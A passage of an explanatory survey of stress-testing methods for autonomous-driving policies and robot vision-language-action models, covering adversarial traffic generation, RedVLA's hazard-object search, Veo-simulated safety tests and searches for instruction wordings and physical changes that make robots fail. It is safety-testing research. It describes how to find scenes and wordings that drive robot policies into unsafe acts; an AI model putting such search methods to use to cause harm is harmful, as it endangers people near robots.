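KING and STRIVE produce a fixed path for the adversary. If a developer improves the policy so that it brakes earlier, the same path may no longer lead to a conflict. *Safe-Sim* (Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024) instead generates the adversary's path during the run.

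SAFE-SIM uses a diffusion model trained on real driving to refine random accelerations and turning rates into a realistic path for the adversary. During the refinement, the program calculates how to change the path to bring the adversary closer to a collision, and shifts it slightly in that direction, while the model pulls it back towards ordinary driving. The simulator executes only the first few moments of the path before generating a new one from everyone's updated positions, so the adversary can adapt if the ego vehicle brakes.

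The same model also drives the surrounding vehicles, without the collision objective, so they react to the ego vehicle as well, unlike replayed traffic.

A tester can also choose how aggressive the adversary is and what kind of collision to aim for. To set the kind of collision, the tester gives the diffusion process a rough path, such as one that would hit the ego vehicle from the side. The process then refines that path instead of starting from pure noise.

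### Behaviour from crash records

A diffusion model of ordinary driving contains little information about what people do just before a crash. Real-world Crash Grounding (RCG), a method by Stoler and colleagues, takes that information from their labelled crash videos. It learns a numerical representation of behaviour from large driving datasets and then adjusts it with the crash data. Existing search methods can use this representation instead of a hand-written formula to choose among possible paths for the adversary. An adversary that drifts on without noticing the ego vehicle can then count as plausible. But the data include only about 144 crashes, so they can't cover many kinds of accident.

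A language model can draw on written knowledge of crashes instead. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues, presents ScenGE, a method that starts from a description of a harmless scene, such as the ego vehicle driving round a corner. It retrieves relevant entries from a collection of 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of situation that precede crashes. The language model uses these entries to invent one adversary that breaks a rule in a believable way, and a template turns the result into a CARLA scenario.

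ScenGE then makes the hazard worse by moving other traffic. Of ten background vehicles, it selects the four most relevant to the ego vehicle and the adversary, and changes 60 percent of each one's path. The objective has three parts:

- closeness to the ego vehicle, which limits its room to escape (weight 0.3)
- smooth motion (weight 0.2)
- a position on the line between the ego vehicle and the adversary, which blocks the view (weight 0.5)

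The largest weight is on blocking the view, so the search can turn a visible pedestrian into something like the van example.

Liu and colleagues tested three policies trained with reinforcement learning, using 800 scenarios from each generation method. The average collision rate was 82.0 percent with ScenGE, 75.1 percent with ChatScene, another method that uses a language model, and between 40.1 and 49.3 percent with four older methods. The paper's main reported gain, 31.96 percent, is the difference in percentage points between ScenGE and the average of the other five methods. The gain over ChatScene is 6.9 points, and ChatScene did slightly better in two of the eight types of scenario.

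A high collision rate is also ambiguous, because the scenarios may be exposing more flaws in the policy or making collisions unavoidable. Liu and colleagues report that surveys of drivers and tests with real vehicles support the realism of their scenarios, which partly addresses this concern.

### CrashDojo

SAFE-SIM and ScenGE both aim for a collision, but a collision alone does not show what was tested. A car braking ahead and a car cutting in from the next lane may both cause a collision, but they call for different responses. An adversary that replans freely may also begin one manoeuvre and end with another. *CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by fixing a request before the run starts that specifies which vehicle will act, which manoeuvre it will perform, how strongly and when. The vehicle's path then adapts to the ego vehicle while the request stays the same.

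The program chooses a vehicle and manoeuvre by linking the road layout to types of crash from a US government classification. A vehicle ahead in the same lane can brake, one in the next lane can cut in or drift over the line, one on an intersecting route can cross the ego vehicle's path, and one on a joining road can merge.

Each combination of vehicle and manoeuvre goes through seven checks. One requires the matching type of crash to make up at least 0.5 percent of crashes on that kind of road in national statistics. Others test whether the vehicle is moving, whether the lanes allow the manoeuvre, whether the manoeuvre would bring the vehicles close together, and whether it is much harsher than recorded driving. Each check can also end with "insufficient evidence".

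The program ranks the combinations by the number of failed checks, then by missing evidence, then by the strength of the accident evidence, and last by how close the vehicles would come. This order prevents a dramatic collision from making up for weak evidence. The program always picks the top-ranked combination, which may still have failed a check.

**Holding the request fixed.** In one scene, the request is a cut-in that starts at 1.4 seconds, lasts 3.5 seconds and moves the vehicle 2.813 metres sideways. The intended sideways movement at time *t* is

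2.813 × (10*u*<sup>3</sup> − 15*u*<sup>4</sup> + 6*u*<sup>5</sup>), with *u* = (*t* − 1.4)/3.5

The expression in brackets rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as *u* does. Halfway through, at 3.15 seconds, the vehicle should have moved 1.41 metres. If the ego vehicle brakes at 3 seconds, the program calculates a new path but keeps the target of 1.41 metres at 3.15 seconds. Without a fixed clock, each new plan could restart the lane change or postpone it.

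**Contact pressure.** Another part of the objective brings the two vehicles together. For each moment at which contact would fit the manoeuvre, the program calculates roughly

(gap in metres)<sup>2</sup>/4 + delay in seconds

and uses the lowest value. A gap of 2 metres now costs as much as contact one second later. In a cut-in, this pressure starts only halfway through the lane change.

The weight on contact pressure also changes during the run, from up to 2.7 times its base value when the vehicles are far from a conflict towards 0.37 times as they converge. A further factor between 0.75 and 1.35, based on recorded driving in similar places, adjusts the weight again.

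Every half second, the program generates five candidate paths with a traffic model similar to SAFE-SIM's. It checks the next half second of each path for speeds above 25 metres per second, and for braking above 6, acceleration above 3 or sideways acceleration above 4 metres per second squared. It also checks for sudden jerks, leaving the road and overlap with other vehicles. The simulator executes the best-scoring path that passes. If none passes, it executes the one with the smallest violation, and the run still counts.

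### CrashDojo against SAFE-SIM

Jing and colleagues ran both methods against two learned planners and three rule-based ones, on 100 nuScenes scenes and 100 nuPlan scenes. Each table cell gives CrashDojo's percentage first and SAFE-SIM's second.

| Planners and scenes | Ego vehicle hit chosen adversary | Ego vehicle hit any vehicle | Adversary hit another vehicle | Time adversary was partly off the road |
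|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, nuPlan | 34.5 / 34.5 | 57.5 / 55.5 | 10.5 / 20.0 | 1.1 / 4.0 |
| Rule-based, nuPlan | 9.7 / 9.7 | 59.0 / 54.3 | 18.7 / 26.0 | 1.8 / 5.2 |
| Learned, nuScenes | 20.5 / 11.5 | 32.5 / 23.0 | 12.0 / 16.0 | 23.7 / 30.5 |
| Rule-based, nuScenes | 7.3 / 8.0 | 22.3 / 19.3 | 14.0 / 14.7 | 24.1 / 31.1 |

CrashDojo's clearest advantage is that its adversary hit fewer bystanders and spent less time off the road in all four groups. On nuScenes it was still partly off the road about a quarter of the time, though some of that comes from mismatches between the recorded positions and the map.

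The evidence that CrashDojo causes more of the intended collisions than SAFE-SIM is weak. Across 1,000 runs with each method, the chosen adversary and the ego vehicle collided 161 times with CrashDojo and 145 times with SAFE-SIM. CrashDojo had more of these collisions in five of the ten combinations of planner and dataset, and fewer in the other five. The whole difference comes from one learned model, Flow Planner, without which the totals are 85 for CrashDojo and 87 for SAFE-SIM. Against PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, CrashDojo's adversary made contact in 3 of 200 runs and SAFE-SIM's in 7. Each combination ran with only one random seed, so some of these differences may be chance.

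CrashDojo looks better when contact with any vehicle is counted, with 424 runs against 378, but these figures are harder to interpret. In 263 of the 424 runs, the ego vehicle hit only vehicles other than the chosen adversary. Those vehicles followed their recorded paths, so replay probably caused some of the collisions.

CrashDojo's collisions with the chosen adversary also tended to be milder than SAFE-SIM's. The median difference in speed at contact was lower in all four groups. For rule-based planners on nuScenes, it was 1.8 metres per second, compared with 3.4 for SAFE-SIM.

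Of the 200 requests, 164 were for a vehicle to change speed in its own lane. Only 14 were for cut-ins and 4 for crossings, and none was for a merge. The results therefore mostly concern cars that slow down ahead, even though the method supports a range of crash types.

A separate experiment on 100 other scenes, with three random seeds, measured what each part contributes. The percentages again refer to contact with the chosen adversary.

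| Version | Diffusion Planner (learned) | IDM (rule-based) |
|---|---|---|
| Full CrashDojo | 23.0 | 14.7 |
| Random adversary | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| Adversary with the shortest time to collision | 11.0 | 13.3 |
| Contact pressure without a specific manoeuvre | 17.3 | 14.0 |
| No guidance towards a collision | 9.0 | 4.3 |

Choosing the right vehicle and manoeuvre mattered a great deal for Diffusion Planner. A random adversary under full guidance made contact no more often than an adversary without guidance. For IDM, the results of the first four versions are too close to tell apart with three seeds. For both planners, contact pressure without a specific manoeuvre made the adversary's motion less like recorded driving, which supports fixing a manoeuvre even where it produces no extra collisions.

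### From a searched path to camera images

All five planners in the CrashDojo comparison received the positions of other vehicles. An end-to-end policy instead needs camera images that show the adversary consistently over time and across all the car's cameras.

CARLA's graphics engine renders the camera images that the policy needs, which let KING attack TransFuser. Policies trained on real images need test images that are closer to real footage. A tester can insert the adversary into a reconstructed street, as NeuroNCAP does, or draw the adversary's path as moving boxes and have an image generator fill in the scene.

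Challenger, a video generator from 2025, produces adversarial recordings in the style of nuScenes, which a developer can feed to any policy that accepts nuScenes data. But *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du et al., 2025) points out that the ego vehicle in these recordings can't interact with the traffic. Such a test is open-loop, so it can show that a policy planned a path into the adversary, but not what would have happened after the policy began to brake.

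Geng and colleagues built a closed-loop platform instead. It runs each recorded traffic scene twice:

1. In the first run, other vehicles replay their recorded movements while the policy drives. The platform stores the policy's path.
2. A traffic prediction model proposes 32 possible paths for one nearby vehicle and gives each a probability.
3. The platform scores each proposal against the stored path and selects the highest score.
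4. In the second run, the adversary follows the selected path. A simulator tracks everyone's position and projects the vehicles and lane markings into each camera's view. An image generator turns these outlines into realistic pictures, using the previous frame to keep the weather and street consistent.
5. The policy plans a path from the pictures, the simulator moves the car, and the cycle repeats twice a second.

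The score for a proposed path is

*p* × *c*<sup>*w*</sup> × e<sup>−*vJ*</sup>

where *p* is its probability under the prediction model, *J* measures how jerky it is, and *w* and *v* are weights. The danger term *c* equals *γ*<sup>*t* − 1</sup>, where *t* is the time step of the first collision and *γ* is a number below 1, so earlier collisions score higher. Suppose *γ* is 0.9, *w* is 1 and the paths are equally smooth. A path with a probability of 5 percent and a collision at step 11 scores 0.017. One with a probability of 10 percent and a collision at step 21 scores only 0.012. The less plausible path wins because it leaves the policy less time to react.

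The platform tested UniAD and VAD, the policies from the original NeuroNCAP study. Adding an adversary cut the share of scenes UniAD completed from 86.7 to 39.8 percent, and VAD's share from 80.6 to 40.8 percent. On a scale where 1 means no collisions, UniAD's collision score fell from 0.89 to 0.55 and VAD's from 0.85 to 0.57. This score is an average over moments in the run, so it isn't a collision rate. The score for staying on the road hardly changed, so collisions explain most of the drop in completed scenes.

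Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the adversary rather than to the generated images. The comparison partly supports this, because both policies completed most scenes on generated images when the traffic was calm. But UniAD detects objects much less reliably in these images, scoring 37.9 on a standard detection measure with real nuScenes images and 18.5 with generated versions of them. A policy with impaired detection might manage calm traffic but fail to detect a car that cuts in. Measuring how often each policy detected the adversary, as Ljungbergh and colleagues did in NeuroNCAP, would help separate the two causes.

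The adversary's path is also fixed once the second run begins. If the policy detects the approaching adversary and slows down, the adversary can't respond, so a more cautious policy may avoid a test that SAFE-SIM or CrashDojo would have continued.

### What each search requires

These methods only require running the policy and observing where it drives, or in CrashDojo's case where it plans to drive. An outside tester could therefore use them on a commercial policy without seeing its internals, if the company allowed access. The methods differ much more in how often they have to run the policy.

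| Method | Gradients | Runs of the policy for one scenario | Crash data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | None | At least 800,000 simulator steps | None |
| KING | Through vehicle motion | Up to about 95 | None |
| STRIVE | Through a traffic model and a stand-in for the policy | One for each round of the search | None |
| SAFE-SIM | Through the adversary's path | One | None |
| CrashDojo | Through the adversary's path | One | Crash types and statistics |
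| Driving in Corner Case | None | Two | None |

The number of runs matters more for end-to-end policies than for planners, because every step needs new images. Geng and colleagues' generator takes about 1.5 seconds per item. At that speed, generating the images for 800,000 steps of adaptive stress testing would take two weeks. Generating them for KING's 95 runs of 80 steps would take about three hours, and for the two runs in *Driving in Corner Case* it would take about a minute if each run lasts ten seconds.

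A method that runs the planner only a few times can still need a lot of computing. CrashDojo runs the planner once, but that run took six to eight minutes on average, compared with about four for SAFE-SIM. These times were measured on mixed hardware. Neither method produced images, so image generation does not explain the times.

Crash data makes it easier to justify calling a behaviour plausible, but it also narrows the search. CrashDojo's statistics describe crashes between human drivers, and its developers matched crash types to road layouts by hand. An end-to-end policy can fail in ways that people rarely do, as VAD did when it drove into stationary vehicles that it had detected. A search that ranks situations by how often they lead human drivers to crash may give such failures a low priority. Adaptive stress testing and KING don't rank situations this way, so they can find these failures,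 along with many implausible crashes.

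## Searching for hazards in robot tasks

Searching for traffic hazards usually means generating the behaviour of another road user. In robot tasks, the robot is often the only thing that moves, so the hazard comes from which objects are on the table, where they are, whether a person's hand is near them, or what the instruction leaves unspecified. For example, a knife lying across a bowl becomes a hazard when someone asks a robot to fetch the bowl.

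Harm is also harder to detect automatically. A driving simulator can count almost any contact between the car and something else as a failure, but a robot arm has to touch things to do its job. An arm told to pick up a mug could injure someone if it gripped a knife instead. Some researchers therefore write rules for specific kinds of harm. Others count every failed task, which is easier but less informative about safety, because a robot that freezes in front of a drawer has failed without hurting anyone.

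### RedVLA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, search for harm directly. Their method adds one object to an ordinary scene and moves it until the robot does something unsafe. The instruction stays the same. In formal terms, the search looks for the starting scene *s* that

maximises *C*(*s*) while *R*(*s*) ≥ *δ*

Here *C* is the expected safety cost when the policy runs from that scene, *R* is the expected task reward, and *δ* is the lowest reward that counts as completing the task. Without the condition on *R*, the search could choose scenes where the policy can't complete the task, such as one with the target object buried under knives.

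The method doesn't enforce that condition literally. Instead, an annotator and a reviewer confirm that a safe way of doing the task still exists. Policies often fail the task once the extra object is there, and in one group of scenarios none of the six policies tested ever completed it.

The safety cost comes in three types. Let *φ*<sub>t</sub> be 1 if an unsafe event happens at step *t* and 0 otherwise. A state-level violation occurs if *φ*<sub>t</sub> = 1 at any step, for example when the gripper closes on a knife or the arm hits a wine bottle. A cumulative violation occurs if the sum of *φ*<sub>t</sub> over the run exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is three, for example, the robot commits a violation when it knocks a bowl for the fourth time. A conditional violation occurs if two events happen in a particular order, such as turning on a stove and then putting a book on the burner.

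An object at the edge of the table would usually have no effect. RedVLA therefore records a policy in the ordinary scene and uses the path of its hand to find three kinds of region:

- grasping regions, where the gripper closes
- transit regions, where the hand travels more than 5 centimetres within a second
- vibration regions, where the hand's height varies by more than 2 centimetres within a second and its vertical direction reverses at least three times

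An annotator then picks an object from a library of knives, forks, bottles, books and crockery, drags it into one of these regions in a 3D editor, and runs a stand-in policy. If nothing unsafe happens, the annotator adjusts the object until something does. Each scenario took about three to five minutes, and the final set has 135.

A scene prepared with the stand-in policy may not work on another policy, whose arm takes a slightly different path. The automatic part of the search corrects for this. It runs the new policy and finds the point *x* where the hand came closest to the object. For hazards that involve grasping, *x* is instead the nearest point at which the gripper closed. The program then moves the object from its position *p* a short distance *α* towards *x*:

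*p*<sub>new</sub> = *p* + *α* × (*x* − *p*)/|*x* − *p*|

Suppose a bottle stands at (0.40, 0.10), measured in metres across the table, and the hand passes closest to it at (0.46, 0.18). The difference is (0.06, 0.08), with length 0.10, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). With a step of 0.05, the bottle moves by (0.03, 0.04) to (0.43, 0.14), halfway to the hand's path. The program then runs the policy again and repeats the process until the policy commits the violation or ten rounds have passed.

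Zhang and colleagues normally used a step of 1 centimetre. Steps above 5 centimetres produced impossible scenes much more often, such as one object inside another. When that happened, the program had to go back and halve the step. The search needs only the robot's movements, so it also works on a policy whose parameters the tester can't see.

### How often the robots did harm

The researchers tested six VLAs on LIBERO tasks. The six include OpenVLA, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and Physical Intelligence's π<sub>0</sub> and π<sub>0.5</sub>. The attack success rate, which is the share of test runs in which the unsafe outcome sought by the tester occurs, ranged from 64.9 percent for OpenVLA to 95.5 percent for π<sub>0.5</sub>. In the original scenes, without the extra object, π<sub>0</sub> caused such outcomes in only 0.5 percent of runs.

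The figures were lower in a separate experiment, in which the researchers reran each policy on the scenes that the search had produced for it, without changing the scenes. The table gives all results in percent.

| Policy | Reported attack success | Unsafe in one run of the fixed scene | Unsafe at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9 | 45.9 | 63.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5 | 70.5 | 85.7 |
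| VLA-Adapter | 89.9 | 64.3 | 81.7 |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6 | 69.5 | 80.5 |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 93.2 | 57.8 | 89.3 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 95.5 | 59.3 | 87.7 |

The gap probably arises because the search stops at the first unsafe run, which gives each policy up to ten chances to fail. For π<sub>0.5</sub>, moving the object made little difference. The violation occurred in 57.0 percent of single runs in the scenes the annotators had prepared, and in 59.3 percent after the search. Averaged over all pairs of policies, including scenes prepared for one policy and tried on another, the search added 10.3 percentage points. A robot that does harm in 59 percent of runs is still very unsafe, but that figure is a better guide than 95.5 percent to how it would behave in one particular kitchen.

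OpenVLA's lower score partly reflects how the results were averaged. The reported averages give equal weight to ten groups of scenarios, although the groups contain between 3 and 35 scenarios each. Conditional hazards make up 14 of the 135 scenarios but four of the ten groups. OpenVLA committed those violations in only 23 to 28 percent of runs, compared with over 91 percent in every state-level group. If each scenario counted equally, OpenVLA's attack success would be about 87 percent and π<sub>0.5</sub>'s about 96 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA scores low on conditional hazards because it is bad at long tasks. For example, it can't set fire to a book on the stove if it fails to turn the stove on.

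This fits a wider pattern in their results. More capable policies also do more harm, because they reach whatever lies on the way to the target more reliably. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completes 97.1 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 76.5 percent for the original, but attacks on it also succeed more often, by 25.6 percentage points.

In 94.7 to 98.6 percent of unsafe runs, the robot completed the task or touched at least one object relevant to it. In the rest, it touched none. This is evidence against another possible explanation for high attack success, that the extra object confuses the policy so badly that the arm flails about. With π<sub>0.5</sub>, the robot completed the task unsafely in 64 percent of all runs, and an ordinary benchmark would have counted these as full successes.

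Touching one relevant object is a weak test, however. In one scenario, the instruction is to turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it, and the annotator places a black book where the robot normally grasps the pot. The stand-in policy turned on the stove and put the book on the burner. This is a fire hazard, but the policy may have reached for a familiar place without recognising what was there. A developer would fix that differently from a policy that recognises the book and still puts it on the burner. Maps of the policies' visual attention suggest that both kinds of failure occur. In some unsafe runs π<sub>0</sub>'s attention covered the knife almost throughout, while in another it almost never covered the wine bottle. Attention doesn't prove understanding, and Zhang and colleagues treat these maps only as a diagnostic aid.

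The researchers repeated the test on real Franka arms running π<sub>0</sub> and π<sub>0.5</sub>. The tasks were to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl, which the robots did more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers then laid a knife on the target object and stood cups along the arm's path. The robots picked up the knife in the cup and pear tasks and knocked over cups in the carrot and pear tasks. The attack success rate was above 80 percent, with ten trials per task. This confirms that the behaviour isn't an artefact of the simulator, at least when the knife lies directly on the target object.

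RedVLA can only find harm that its rules describe, caused by objects in its library. The library contains no people, so the method can't test whether a robot arm would hit someone's hand.

### A guard trained on unsafe runs

Researchers can also use the runs from a search to train a second model to recognise danger. Zhang and colleagues built one for π<sub>0</sub>, called SimpleVLA-Guard. At each step, a small neural network estimates the risk from π<sub>0</sub>'s internal activity, and the guard stops the robot if the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold changes during a run because the estimates tend to rise towards the end even when nothing is wrong.

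The data consisted of 400 safe and 400 unsafe runs from ten long tasks. Half of the safe runs included a hazardous object that the robot dealt with safely. Without those runs, the guard could have learned to stop the robot whenever a knife was on the table. The researchers kept two of the ten tasks out of training to test the guard on unfamiliar tasks.

| | Tasks used in training | Tasks kept out of training |
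|---|---|---|
| Attack success without the guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Attack success with the guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of success on ordinary tasks | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

The paper's largest reduction, 59.5 percent, is a difference in percentage points and removes about two thirds of the unsafe runs. On unfamiliar tasks, nearly half of the runs were still unsafe. All the hazards came from the same search and library, so the experiment doesn't show how the guard would respond to a new kind of hazard. Stopping the robot also isn't always enough, because it can keep the gripper from closing on a knife but can't turn off a stove that the robot has already turned on.

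### Hazards in a generated video

A physics simulator needs a 3D model and physical properties for everything in the scene, which takes a lot of work for a pair of scissors on a laptop and even more for a human hand. Google DeepMind avoided this by running its robot policies in a version of its video model Veo. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, describe how a test works:

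1. Take an image of a real table from the robot's overhead camera.
2. Ask an image editor, in words, to add or change something.
3. Use one version of Veo to generate the edited scene as the robot's other three cameras would see it.
4. Give the images and an instruction to the policy, which returns a sequence of movements.
5. Use another version of Veo, trained further on robot recordings, to generate what the cameras would see during those movements. Give the new images to the policy and continue for eight seconds.

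A person then watches the video and judges the outcome.

A filter can reject many dangerous requests before the robot moves, such as one to pour bleach over an electronic device. The researchers wanted scenes in which only running the policy would show whether it was safe. They generated candidate scenes with matching instructions and used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to screen them. A candidate passed only if it contained a hazard and neither the image nor the instruction was enough to resolve the danger. It also needed either an ambiguity, such as which bottle to pick up, where to put it or how to hold it, or a person in the workspace whom a wrong movement could injure.

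In one such scene, a person's hand is near a red block and the instruction is "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper moves to the block and touches the hand. In another, scissors lie on an open laptop and the instruction is to close the laptop. The robot closes it on the scissors, which could break the screen. The researchers rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

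The two cases show that the simulator can correctly predict a hazard before anyone risks a real hand. They don't show how often, because the study doesn't report the number of scenes tried or the number of false alarms. Repeating only the scenes that looked dangerous also can't reveal real hazards that the simulator showed as safe, the mistake an optimism bias would cause.

### What the 1,600 real trials tested

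Choromanski and colleagues also ran more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed ALOHA robots to check the simulator's predictions of ordinary task success, rather than of harm. They tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved.

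The researchers measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they identified the other policies that the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it, and took the largest real difference in success rate between it and any of them. They then averaged these differences over all policies. A perfect ranking scores zero. If two policies really succeed 60 and 50 percent of the time and the simulator reverses them, the score is 0.10.

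The researchers also tested edited scenes, which they recreated on real tables. They changed the background with a coloured cloth, added a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or asked the robot to handle an unfamiliar object. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would matter least and unfamiliar objects most. The simulator's rank violation was 0.06, and predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86. The correlation is based on only a handful of conditions, so a few more could change it a lot.

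When the researchers compared five policies under each kind of change, the simulator's predictions were most reliable for backgrounds and toys. Every policy did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to predict. This limits the simulator's use in safety tests, because a hazard is often an object that rarely appears in the training data. The videos did show that policies commonly failed by going for a familiar object instead. For example, a robot told to put a pink brush in a bowl went for a banana, which it knew from training.

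Eight seconds is also too short for many conditional hazards. A run in RedVLA's simulator can last 26 seconds, which is long enough for the robot to turn on a stove and then put something on it. Veo still has difficulty simulating contact with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

### Changing the instruction

The same task can have hundreds of wordings, and a VLA may handle one and fail on the next. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) used a vision-language model, GPT-4o, to search for wordings that fail. For a set of *N* instructions *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>N</sub>, their method minimises

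*R*(*c*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *R*(*c*<sub>N</sub>) − *D*

where *R* is the robot's success with an instruction and *D* measures how varied the set is. Every instruction must describe something the robot learned to do and can do in the current scene.

GPT-4o receives an image of the scene and a short task name such as "open drawer" and writes several sets of instructions. The program keeps the most varied set, runs each instruction in a physics simulator and adds the ones that fail to the next prompt as examples. GPT-4o then tends to write more instructions of the kind that failed.

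On CALVIN, a set of simulated tasks, the 3D-Diffuser policy succeeded 90 percent of the time with the original instructions but only 53 percent with the new ones. On RLBench, another set, success fell from 79 to 3 percent. OpenVLA picked up a drink can in 76.0 percent of runs with the benchmark's standard instruction and 30.8 percent with the new ones. It succeeded when told to grip the can gently and lift it off the surface, but failed when told to use its gripper to gently grasp the can. Karnik and colleagues found no clear pattern in OpenVLA's failures.

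Some of the new wordings may change the task slightly. One training instruction in RLBench is to put a lid on "the white jar", while the new version is to grip the jar lid and close it firmly. If the scene contains several jars, the robot can no longer tell from the instruction which one to close. Such failures may still be useful to a developer, but they don't show that the policy misunderstood a clear request.

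Most of these failures are harmless. To look for harm, the researchers also generated instructions for 3D-Diffuser and checked whether objects fell off the table. The policy carried out openly destructive instructions, but it also knocked things down after harmless ones, such as a request to rotate a blue object by 10 degrees and keep it in place. A filter that checks only the instruction would not catch these cases. The evidence is only a few examples, though. Another of the supposedly harmless instructions was to move the arm's base without moving the arm, which a fixed arm probably can't do.

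Later methods have concentrated on finding varied instructions that make robots fail. A program trained to do this by reinforcement learning can get the full reward by repeating one wording that always works, with small changes. *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) presents DAERT, a method designed to avoid this. DAERT builds on the evaluation of a uniform policy, which gives every option the same chance, and so keeps generating different instructions that still cause failures. Against π<sub>0</sub> and OpenVLA in a physics simulator, it reduced average task success from 93.33 to 5.85 percent.

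That figure describes instructions that DAERT selected because they cause failures, so it doesn't estimate how often the robots would fail with instructions from ordinary users. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) pursue the same aim in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*. They use quality-diversity search, a family of methods that look for the strongest example of each of many kinds instead of the strongest one overall.

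The training data probably explain these failures. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues audited several widely used collections of robot recordings and found little variety in the instructions. A policy may also learn to guess the task from the scene. When Zhang and colleagues gave π<sub>0</sub> an empty instruction in ordinary LIBERO scenes, it still completed 47 percent of the tasks. If a policy relies so little on its instructions, adding "but leave the knife alone" may not make it safer.

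### Changing the light, the table or the object's angle

Physical changes can also make a robot fail without adding anything dangerous to the scene. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, searched over three of them: the angle at which an object lies, the position, spread and brightness of a lamp, and the position of a picture or barcode on the tabletop. The search maximises

−Σ cos(*a*<sub>i</sub>, *b*<sub>i</sub>) + *λ* × *F*

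Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is the robot's action at step *i* in the ordinary scene and *b*<sub>i</sub> is its action in the changed one. The cosine is 1 when the two actions point in the same direction, so the first term rewards changes that push the robot off its usual course. *F* is 1 if the task fails, and its weight *λ* is large because a robot can take a different route and still succeed.

The program draws ten settings from a bell-shaped distribution, tries them in a physics simulator, and shifts the distribution towards the ones that disrupted the policy most. It repeats this for up to 50 rounds. The table shows average failure rates, in percent, for ordinary scenes, scenes changed at random, and scenes changed by the search.

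| Policy | Ordinary scenes | Object angle, random / searched | Light, random / searched | Picture on table, random / searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56.0 / 83.0 | 38.0 / 63.0 | 33.0 / 71.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42.0 / 68.0 | 26.0 / 48.0 | 21.0 / 56.0 |
| UniVLA | 7.3 | 49.5 / 88.0 | 12.5 / 34.5 | 14.3 / 63.8 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 4.0 | 35.0 / 86.0 | 5.0 / 12.0 | 12.0 / 46.0 |

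The results from random settings are a better guide to ordinary use. Random lighting barely affected π<sub>0.5</sub>, but turning an object to a random angle made it fail about nine times as often as usual. The worst settings are a small part of all those possible. On one set of tasks, the angles the search found made π<sub>0.5</sub> fail 98 percent of the time, but the rate dropped to 18 percent when the researchers widened the range of those angles tenfold.

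These are failures to complete a task, and many would do no damage. The search can also turn an object to any angle, and the study reports no check that a competent robot could still do the job. An upside-down bowl, for example, can't hold anything. All three kinds of change produced failures in tests on a real arm. The arm also made jerky, swinging movements that Liu and colleagues consider dangerous to people nearby, but they didn't measure harm separately.

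After further training on these scenes, π<sub>0.5</sub>'s failure rate fell from 85.8 to 56.8 percent at the searched angles and rose from 4 to 5 percent in ordinary scenes.

### Predicting failure without running the robot

Eva-VLA needs hundreds of simulated runs for each search. *Predictive Red Teaming*, from Google DeepMind (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), takes less work because it tests the policy on edited images instead of running it in the changed scene. The method takes images from the start of ordinary runs and uses an image editor to change the lighting or the table's colour, add objects, or put a person next to the table. It feeds the edited images to the policy and compares the policy's internal representation of each one with those of training images. If the distance is above a threshold, the method flags the image as unfamiliar.

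The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of images flagged. The researchers choose the flagging threshold so that the prediction is correct in normal conditions. For a policy that normally succeeds 65 percent of the time, the method flags 35 percent of normal images. If it flags 80 of 100 images edited to have blue light, it predicts 20 percent success under blue light.

Majumdar and colleagues compared such predictions with more than 500 real trials, covering two policies and twelve conditions. The predicted and real rankings of the conditions had correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 for the two policies. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 real trials per condition, chance alone could produce an average difference of up to about 9 points, so the trials could not have confirmed much better predictions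 for the first policy.

Surprisingly, changing the height of the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65 to about 10 percent, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. The trials measured only whether the robot grasped the object, so the second result isn't evidence that the person was safe.

The researchers also used the predictions to decide where to collect more data. They recorded about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst. Further training on these demonstrations raised success in those conditions two- to sevenfold.

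### What each method needs

| Method | Where the policy runs | Use of a real robot | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedVLA | Physics simulator | Small check afterwards | Listed kinds of harm |
| Veo simulator | World model | To check predictions | Task failure or visibly unsafe behaviour |
| Embodied red teaming | Physics simulator | None | Task failure, with a few examples of falling objects |
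| DAERT | Physics simulator | None | Task failure |
| Eva-VLA | Physics simulator | Small check afterwards | Task failure |
| Predictive red teaming | Nowhere, since the policy only processes edited images | To measure normal success and check predictions | Predicted task failure |

The physics simulators can detect a force or a broken rule at every step, but someone has to build each object and write each rule. The Veo simulator can show a hand or a laptop after a one-sentence edit, but a person has to watch the video, and the model is least reliable at simulating contact, which determines whether anyone gets hurt. Predictive red teaming needs the least computing, but it can't distinguish a robot that stops from one that hits somebody.

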